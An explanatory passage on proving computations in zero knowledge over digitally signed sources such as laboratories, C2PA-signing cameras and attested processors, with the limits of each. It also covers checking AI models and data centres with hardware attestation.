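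Some computations still give the right result if a few of the answers they receive from outside are wrong. Earlier work used this property, called robustness, to let a verifier check a computation with only a few questions. Chiesa and colleagues point out that privacy would also require those questions to reveal nothing about the secret. A question about a molecule's structure obviously reveals something, but questions in other applications may not.

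### Signed answers and their price

In the proof, the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the question itself. A digital signature removes this obstacle. The laboratory uses a private key to sign each question together with its answer, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The drug company then proceeds as follows.

1. Ask. It sends the molecule to the laboratory and receives signed test results.
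2. Record. It keeps all the questions, answers and signatures secret.
3. Prove. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a set of results for which the calculation gives the claimed outcome, and that every signature is valid.

Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the usual proof methods apply. If secure hash functions exist, these methods work for every computation that consults a signed source. Signatures also allow fast verification, which is impossible in general without them or some other assumption. A cheating prover would have to forge a signature on a false answer.

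The partner learns nothing about the molecule's structure, but the drug company has to reveal it to the laboratory. This may be acceptable for a company that already uses an outside laboratory. Both the drug company and the partner must also trust the laboratory to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key secret, since anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like.

The proof also assumes that a source always gives the same answer to the same question, but people and experiments do not. Suppose one radiologist in five would call a borderline scan "clear". A hospital that asks ten radiologists has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one signed "clear", and it can build a valid proof on that answer alone. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the hospital to name the radiologist in advance, or the radiologists to publish how many times they have judged each committed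 scan.

Signatures also depend on secure cryptography. Many now use the 256-bit elliptic curves on the NSA's December 2026 list, and an attacker who broke those curves could sign in a laboratory's name. Chiesa and colleagues' method can use signatures built from hash functions instead.

### Signed sources in use

The same approach works for other sources, but each signature covers only what its owner or device could observe.

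| Signed source | What a signature shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | The device recorded this image | Someone staged the scene or scanned the wrong patient |
| Laboratory | The laboratory reported this result for this sample | Someone swapped the sample |
| Doctor | The doctor gave this judgement | The judgement is mistaken |
| Database | The database gave this answer to this query | The entry is false or out of date |
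| Trusted processor | The processor ran this program on this input | The input is false, or someone has extracted the key |

Some cameras already on the market sign their images using C2PA, an open standard for attaching a signed history to an image or other file. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, several camera manufacturers and editing tools now add these histories automatically, and some image generators use them to mark their output as synthetic. The history can also record whether the creator allows AI training. A company could then prove that every image in its committed dataset has a signed permission.

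Cropping or resizing an image invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust that software, and an attacker who compromises it can sign any image. With a zero-knowledge proof, the editor can instead prove that the new image was cropped from a signed original, without revealing the part that was removed. Neither method helps if someone uses a signing camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen.

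For databases and AI models, the signer can be a processor with a protected area that holds a key. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that modern central processors and some AI chips can give evidence that nobody has tampered with the code, that they have loaded the expected model, and that they are running it in an encrypted environment. This approach avoids most of the extra computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires.

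In return, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage the keys. Protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited, so the workshop's participants also discussed sealed enclosures and ways to detect tampering. Current systems are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Physical access is especially important when a government wants to check a data centre that a rival state controls. According to the workshop summary, signatures from chips inside the building are not enough on their own against such an opponent. Sensors that measure power use or other physical signals from outside would give much less detail about the activity, but some kinds of manipulation would be harder to hide from them. Having less detail can also be an advantage, because it reveals fewer commercial secrets.
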